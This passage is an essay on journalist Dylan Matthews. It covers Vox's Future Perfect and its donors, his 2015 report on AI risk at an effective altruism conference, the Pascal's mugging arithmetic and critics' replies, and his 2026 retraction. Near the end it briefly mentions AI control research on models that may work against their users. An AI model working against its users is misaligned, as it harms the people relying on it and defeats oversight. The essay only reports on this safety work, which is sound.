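Matthews and Klein had long discussed what they would write about if told only to cover the most important things in the world, particularly those other journalists neglected. Importance and neglectedness are two of Open Philanthropy's three criteria. Their discussions resulted in Future Perfect, a Vox section that Matthews led with the editor Elbert Ventura. It opened on 15 October 2018. Matthews told Nieman Lab, in *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018), that effective altruism was a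 good lens for subjects such as animal welfare, which newspapers tended to treat as something for animal rights people.

The Rockefeller Foundation paid $380,000 over Future Perfect's first 14 months. It gave very little editorial direction, according to 80,000 Hours' *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things*. The EA Forum's *Future Perfect* lists the later major donors as James McClave in 2020, Animal Charity Evaluators in 2020 and 2021, and the BEMC Foundation from 2021 to 2023. Animal Charity Evaluators is the awkward donor because it recommends animal charities and the section reported on animal welfare.

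Bankman-Fried's foundation gave the section $200,000 in August 2022 for a reporting project. That December, a Vox Media spokeswoman said the company had spent $14,000 of it and intended to return nearly all the money if someone set up a fund to repay victims, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Media companies start returning money linked to former CEO of failed cryptocurrency* (2022). FTX collapsed three months after the grant arrived, so the money had little time to affect coverage, and it could not have affected anything Matthews wrote between 2013 and 2015.

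Vox's author page for Matthews disclosed that foundations and individual donors helped pay for Future Perfect, and said that editorial decisions were separate from fundraising. Its writers could cover organisations they had personally donated to, as long as they said so where relevant.

### Understanding or advocacy

The favourable reading is that Matthews understood his subject because he was close to it. He knew the arguments well enough to explain them, and people like Karnofsky let him watch them at work. A reporter with no interest in moral philosophy would probably have made the 2013 donors look like eccentrics. In a talk to effective altruists titled *Future Perfect*, Kelsey Piper describes his earlier articles on the movement as "some favorable and some kind of uncertain". She was a member of the movement and his colleague at Future Perfect, but his record supports her description.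 In 2015 he attacked the movement's interest in AI, and in December 2022 he harshly criticised its culture while Vox still held most of Bankman-Fried's grant.

Critics of Future Perfect worry about its choice of subjects. Defector's *Sam Bankman-Fried Is Where Media Patronage Was Always Headed* finds it hard to blame a newsroom for taking money where it can, but wants people to watch how such money shapes the agenda and whom it empowers. A donor can have this effect without interfering in any article, because paying for a section on effective altruist themes leads Vox to publish more articles on those themes and hire people who want to write them. In her launch announcement, *Vox has a new department, Future Perfect, covering the world*, Piper considered how wider publicity would affect the movement, a question organisers usually ask more than reporters do. She thought it might bring in energy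 and influence, but might also water down the ideas.

After a forum member complained that one of his pieces might put off people outside the centre-left, Matthews replied that he cared a lot about persuading readers of "core EA ideas", such as impartial giving and the importance of poverty, animals and future people. He apologised for any offence. Because Vox's readers leaned left, he chose arguments that he thought would make sense to them. Columnists routinely do this, and it isn't dishonest, but the arguments they choose for their readers are not always the ones that convinced them.

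These comments came well after the early articles, so they are weak evidence of what he intended in 2013. The articles themselves are better evidence. He got most of the facts right and reported that earning to give was not for everyone, but the profile included no critics, and his attack on Schwarzman took the movement's view of charity for granted. His closeness probably affected which questions he asked more than how accurately he reported the answers. He saw the problem himself when he considered writing a book about effective altruism and doubted that readers outside the movement would find him credible.

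## The 2015 conference report on AI risk and its retraction in 2026

In 2015 Matthews agreed to speak on a panel at Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference, held on Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August. He asked whether the organisers could pay for his flight and hotel. They told him they were short of cash, and he felt ashamed of having asked, because he thought the money should obviously go to bed nets. He tells the story in *How effective altruism went from a niche movement to a billion-dollar force* (2022).

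### What he expected and what he found

Matthews expected to hear about bed nets at the conference because he had reported on them. In his retraction, *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he recalls that he knew the movement mostly through people who earned to give, like those in his 2013 profile. He thought of effective altruists as "the bednets and cage-free commitments people" (cage-free commitments are food companies' promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens). AI had already come up in his April 2015 profile of Open Philanthropy, and in August 2014 he had interviewed Nick Bostrom for Vox about *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on machines that could outthink people. He was still surprised by how much of the conference weekend AI took up.

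Bostrom, Elon Musk, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) discussed AI on a panel at the conference. Matthews called it the "most hyped event" there, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), and most of his own conversations were about AI. Other speakers covered different causes. Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's money to education, development and renewable energy, spoke just before the panel. Jeff Kaufman, the programmer from the 2013 profile, argued for putting global poverty first. He had expected to sit on a panel and found out only two hours beforehand that he was giving a talk, as he explains in *Why Global Poverty?* (2015).

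Matthews's 2015 Vox article, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity*, began by crediting effective altruism with saving lives and taking the suffering of farm animals seriously. But he thought the movement was turning from global poverty to "computer science research to forestall an artificial intelligence–provoked apocalypse", and several people at the conference had told him that poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

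Two people from the Centre for Effective Altruism replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that those who put AI first were a minority, that dismissing the suffering of the poor was indefensible, and that the movement remained a "big tent". They were right that AI was a minority concern in 2015. MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford each had a budget of only about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's August 2015 overview of the risks from advanced AI. But the movement was heading in the direction Matthews described, and by mid-2022 Open Philanthropy had given more than $480 million to causes it considered longtermist.

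### Pascal's mugging

When Matthews raised doubts about AI risk, people commonly told him that even a tiny chance of reducing it matters more than fighting global poverty, because so many people could live in the future. They used Bostrom's estimate that there could be 10⁵² future lives of 100 years each if humanity spreads between the stars and learns to run human minds on computers.

In a passage that Ball (2021) reposted in *My expected value is bigger than yours*, Matthews asked readers to imagine a wizard who says humans will go extinct unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. Even if you think there is only a 0.00000000000000001 percent chance that he is right, multiplying that chance by 10⁵² lives implies that you ought to pay him.

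This is a version of Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to outweigh every ordinary consideration. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, described it in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), in which a mugger demands five dollars and threatens to kill a number of simulated people too large to write out. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the mugger instead offers Blaise Pascal any finite reward he likes. However little the victim believes them, both muggers can name a number big enough to make paying look worthwhile.

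The published figures are inconsistent. Matthews's 10⁻¹⁷ percent is a probability of 10⁻¹⁹, which multiplied by 10⁵² gives 10³³ expected lives, but Vox printed 10³². He apparently dropped a zero when he copied Bostrom's figure of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰ and gives the printed result.

Bostrom's own comparison is off by much more. He allowed only a 1 percent chance that his estimate of future lives was correct, so the expected gain is 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰, or 10³⁰ lives. He described it as a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, which is only 10²⁰ lives, ten billion times too small. Matthews then paraphrased this as "100 billion more lives" than preventing the genocide of a billion people, replacing multiplication with addition. None of these errors changes the result of the comparison for the person facing the wizard, because $10 spent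 on bed nets saves 0.004 lives at $2,500 a life, and even the smallest of these figures is vastly larger.

Most of Matthews's critics replied that the case for working on AI does not depend on tiny probabilities. Ryan Carey, in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015), pointed out that Yudkowsky had presented Pascal's mugging as an unsolved puzzle and that MIRI had rejected such reasoning years before. MIRI confirmed this in *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015). MIRI thought a catastrophe from AI was likely if nobody tried to prevent one, and would have worked on something else if it had thought the risk was very small.

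Bostrom had added to the confusion by telling the conference that people had a "low" probability of making a difference. He later explained to MIRI that he meant the chance that any one member of the audience would save the world. He compared working on AI risk to volunteering for a presidential campaign. Carey quoted an estimate by Robert Wiblin, formerly of Giving What We Can, that one volunteer has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging an American presidential election. Few people think it irrational to volunteer at those odds. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* gives the same answer.

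The case for spending on AI safety doesn't have to depend on future generations. At $2,500 a life, $1 billion would save 400,000 people from malaria, if net charities could use that much. To save as many of the seven billion people then alive, in expectation, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 17,500. Expecting that large a reduction might be too optimistic, but the number is ordinary enough for people to argue about.

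These replies don't show that Matthews misreported the conference. A commenter who had also attended wrote under Carey's post that people "definitely used this reasoning". They also don't solve the puzzle. Yudkowsky's practical advice was that if something has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, something else must have a better chance. This is a good reason to refuse the wizard, because the same $10 would do more to prevent extinction elsewhere. But the money would still go to preventing extinction, with nothing left for bed nets, which is what Matthews had objected to.

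### Made-up probabilities

Matthews also complained that the probabilities "are literally just made up". Giving MIRI $1,000 might cut the chance of AI killing everyone by 10⁻¹⁷, which, multiplied by 10⁵² lives, saves 10³⁵ lives, as he wrote. Or it might cut the chance by only 10⁻⁶⁵, which saves 10⁻¹³ of a life. In that case the donor should have bought nets, because $1,000 spent on nets would save 0.4 lives. The AI donation is better than nets if it reduces the risk by more than about 4 × 10⁻⁵³, but Matthews did not believe that anyone understood the risk well enough to tell whether the reduction was closer to 10⁻¹⁷ or 10⁻⁶⁵.

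The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, on Slate Star Codex, that Matthews's lower figure is absurd. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him up, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up. A newspaper then reports a tied presidential election between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, and the researcher turns out to have won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander's estimates for these events multiply to 10⁻⁶⁵. He read Matthews's figure as 10⁻⁶⁶ and called it ten times less likely than the tornado story. The product Matthews printed implies 10⁻⁶⁵, which makes the two equally likely but barely weakens Alexander's objection.

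Alexander thought Matthews was adding zeros until the answer agreed with his intuition. He saw this as a threat to the whole movement, which depends on the principle that "when math tells you something weird, you at least consider trusting the math". People who reject that principle, he argued, would never have bought deworming pills or worried about chickens.

Another commenter on Carey's post defended Matthews, interpreting him as saying that nobody has evidence for preferring one tiny probability to another, so the value of a donation today depends on assumptions with very large error bars. But if a donor thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the higher figure is right and a 99 percent chance that the lower one is, the average is about 10⁻¹⁹. The donation still saves 10³³ expected lives, because the higher figure dominates the average.

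That reasoning made the wizard hard to refuse. Refusing him by arithmetic alone means putting the chance that his claim is true below about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁵, and someone who mistrusts numbers like 10⁻⁶⁶ should mistrust that one too. Matthews's complaint about made-up numbers therefore works only if he can also justify ignoring very small probabilities, which he didn't try to do.

Carey argued that people who are unsure about AI should put their guesses nearer to 50 percent than to zero, because being deeply uncertain is different from being deeply sceptical. This is reasonable when estimating whether advanced AI would be dangerous, but much less convincing when estimating whether a particular $1,000 would make it safer. Another commenter told Carey that he had seen good arguments that such AI would be bad for humanity, but much weaker ones that anyone could change the outcome.

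### Research that might hasten the danger

Alexander's tornado example also leaves out the possibility that a donation does harm. The donation's net effect is the chance that it prevents a catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one. That difference can be arbitrarily small, or negative, even when neither chance is absurdly small.

Matthews raised this briefly in 2015. He found it hard to think of any way to tackle the problem except more AI research, which "might increase the likelihood of the very apocalypse this camp frets over". Carey replied that people worried about AI were also briefing politicians, winning over other researchers and forecasting the technology, and that those doing technical work aimed to make safety advance faster than raw capability. He thought it would be odd if all of these activities raised the risk.

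But a single project that greatly speeds up the technology can outweigh many harmless ones, and in 2015 nobody could know which project that might be. This objection was a small part of the article, but it has held up better than the rest.

### Computer scientists and computer science

The most quoted line in the article was Matthews's remark that "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that computer science research was the best way to save the world. Wiblin (2015), in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*, answered that the first people to worry were more often mathematicians, philosophers and researchers who worked across fields, and that computer scientists had been rather resistant. He had been studying genetics and economics himself. He also wrote that the belief was not flattering, because most of those who held it early on thought they were unqualified to help,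 and many became despondent.

Wiblin's better argument was that the charge would prove nothing even if it were true. If the people worried about AI were chefs and musicians, critics would dismiss them as amateurs. Anyone who discounts both experts and amateurs can't learn from either. The first people to worry about nuclear weapons were probably close to physics, and that was no reason to ignore them.

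Matthews's suspicion makes more sense when applied to the proposed solutions. As a commenter on Wiblin's post suggested, computer scientists may be right that AI is dangerous but too quick to assume that the solution is more computer science, when it might be political lobbying.

Some readers thought the article was mainly about the movement's culture and that the critics had missed this. One commented on Carey's post that Matthews was worried about the lack of diversity, self-congratulation and how some people focused on extinction treated those focused on poverty. Matthews also worried about meta charities, the kind he had recommended in his giving guide eight months earlier. "If you take meta-charity too far," he wrote, the movement becomes good at expanding itself "but not necessarily good at actually helping people". The essay *EA risks falling into a meta trap* quotes this line and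 agrees. The two people from the Centre for Effective Altruism also accepted that there was "some truth" in the charge of self-congratulation.

This defence is partly fair, since none of those complaints depends on whether AI is dangerous. But Matthews connected the two subjects when he wrote that the movement's demographics produced "intellectual blinders" that gave rise to "the AI obsession". He used the culture to explain why people believed the argument before showing that the argument was wrong.

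Most of the effective altruists Matthews knew thought the article was very bad, which he found painful. The organisers had let journalists report freely on everything at the 2015 conference. By his account, they changed that rule for every later conference because of his reporting.

### The 2022 article

Seven years later, Matthews looked back in a long article for Vox. The movement that couldn't afford his plane ticket now had "roughly $26.6 billion" behind it. That figure was the sum of two estimated fortunes, Sam Bankman-Fried's $12.8 billion and Dustin Moskovitz's $13.8 billion, both of which had been more than twice as large at their peaks. In 2021, Bankman-Fried's foundation had offered effective altruists free housing in the Bahamas and $10,000 each.

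He had already given up much of his 2015 position. He wrote that he had been wrong "for a silly reason". He had found the idea of superintelligent AI ridiculous and thought the people worried about it had read too much science fiction. AI was now improving too quickly for him to ignore, but he had much less faith that anyone knew what to do about it.

Matthews was particularly worried about "sign uncertainty", or not knowing whether an action helps or harms. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had given $30 million to OpenAI, which later made GPT-3, partly to create a good setting for safety research. Matthews wrote that the grant might have done that, or might just have sped up the technology. This was one reason he had not started giving to AI or longtermist causes, whereas he knew he was helping when he paid for bed nets.

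In the article, Matthews also wrote that effective altruism had changed his life "overwhelmingly for the better" by getting him out of the narrow world of Washington politics, and that he was proud of the lives bed nets had saved. But he feared that longtermism would put off ordinary people and that a movement so dependent on a few rich donors could "all come crashing down". One of the two fortunes collapsed about three months later.

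### The 2026 retraction

Matthews retracted his 2015 conference report on the Effective Altruism Forum on 15 April 2026, writing, "It is extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong." He named three people he had met at the conference. Chris Olah, then at Google, later helped found Anthropic and the field of mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens inside neural networks. Amanda Askell, then writing a doctorate in philosophy, became responsible for the personality of Anthropic's model Claude. Buck Shlegeris, then a programmer at PayPal, founded Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Two of the three had not yet committed their careers to AI in 2015, but all had done so within the following decade.

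Matthews retracted his dismissal of the possibility that AI would improve quickly and transform society. He did not think he had been wrong simply for failing to share these people's view, since they disagreed with one another in 2015 and still do.

Matthews blamed two habits of judgement. First, he had assumed that computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for the danger if it were real, so he took their lack of preparation as evidence against it. He now thinks these institutions are worse at predicting the future than he had supposed, or have less reason to try. Second, he had thought of himself as a "grumpy empiricist" and distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but a machine that could outsmart people required too many leaps of imagination.

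Matthews now gives much more weight to the community that predicted all this, partly because of its recent forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness* projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and actual investment was on course to reach $650–700 billion. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford forecast 2025 very well, and their main mistake was underestimating AI companies' revenue.

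This is decent evidence about those forecasters, but weaker evidence about the community. Matthews chose three people who became influential, and people who back an unusual idea that turns out to be wrong seldom appear in essays like his. He partly acknowledges this by mentioning the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose predictions often failed. He also discloses his job at the former Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety.

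Matthews is still extremely sceptical of predictions that the economy will grow by 30 percent a year, though he says he would have rejected them outright in 2015. He does not expect AI to be running robot factories in the desert soon, but he intends to hear out people who do.

Matthews never mentions Pascal's mugging in the retraction. He admits he was wrong about how likely AI was to become powerful and how much it would matter, but Pascal's mugging is about what to do when a probability really is tiny. The comparison between AI and the wizard no longer applies, because AI has succeeded and nobody now has to appeal to a probability of 10⁻¹⁷ to justify worrying about it. Someone who wanted to spend everything on a one in a trillion trillion chance of saving 10⁵² people would still face the same objection as in 2015, and Matthews has given no reason to think that objection was mistaken.

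### Whether being right helped

That summer, henryaj replied in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, accepting that Matthews had been wrong but arguing that the people who were right may have made things worse. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the kind they prefer. They meant it as a safety technique, but it also helped turn language models into useful products. Other effective altruists worked out how predictably models improve with size, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. Amodei pushed OpenAI to use ten thousand Nvidia chips on a single model while many colleagues doubted it would work, and later left to co-found Anthropic.

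Matthews raised this objection in 2015 and again in 2022, but it now includes specific names. As henryaj admits, nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. The effective altruists shortened the world's time to prepare by a year if another company would have built the same models a year later, and by far more if nobody else would have paid for such large models for a decade.

The good done by the safety movement is just as hard to measure. One commenter on the forum doubted that it had changed much. Companies want reliable products, the commenter argued, so they would have studied how their models work anyway, and films like *The Terminator* had already made the public familiar with dangerous machines. Others answered that effective altruists had staffed government safety institutes and independent testing groups. They also credited Redwood with pioneering AI control, the study of how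 to use a model safely even if it may be working against its users. These are real achievements, but nobody has shown how much they reduce the chance of a disaster.

In an argument that would have surprised Matthews in 2015, another commenter pointed out that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The commenter valued the pledge at roughly $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has ever disbursed. If a tenth of that went to global health, it would be almost $3.8 billion. But the money depends on Anthropic keeping its value, and so on the company continuing to build the technology its founders were worried about.
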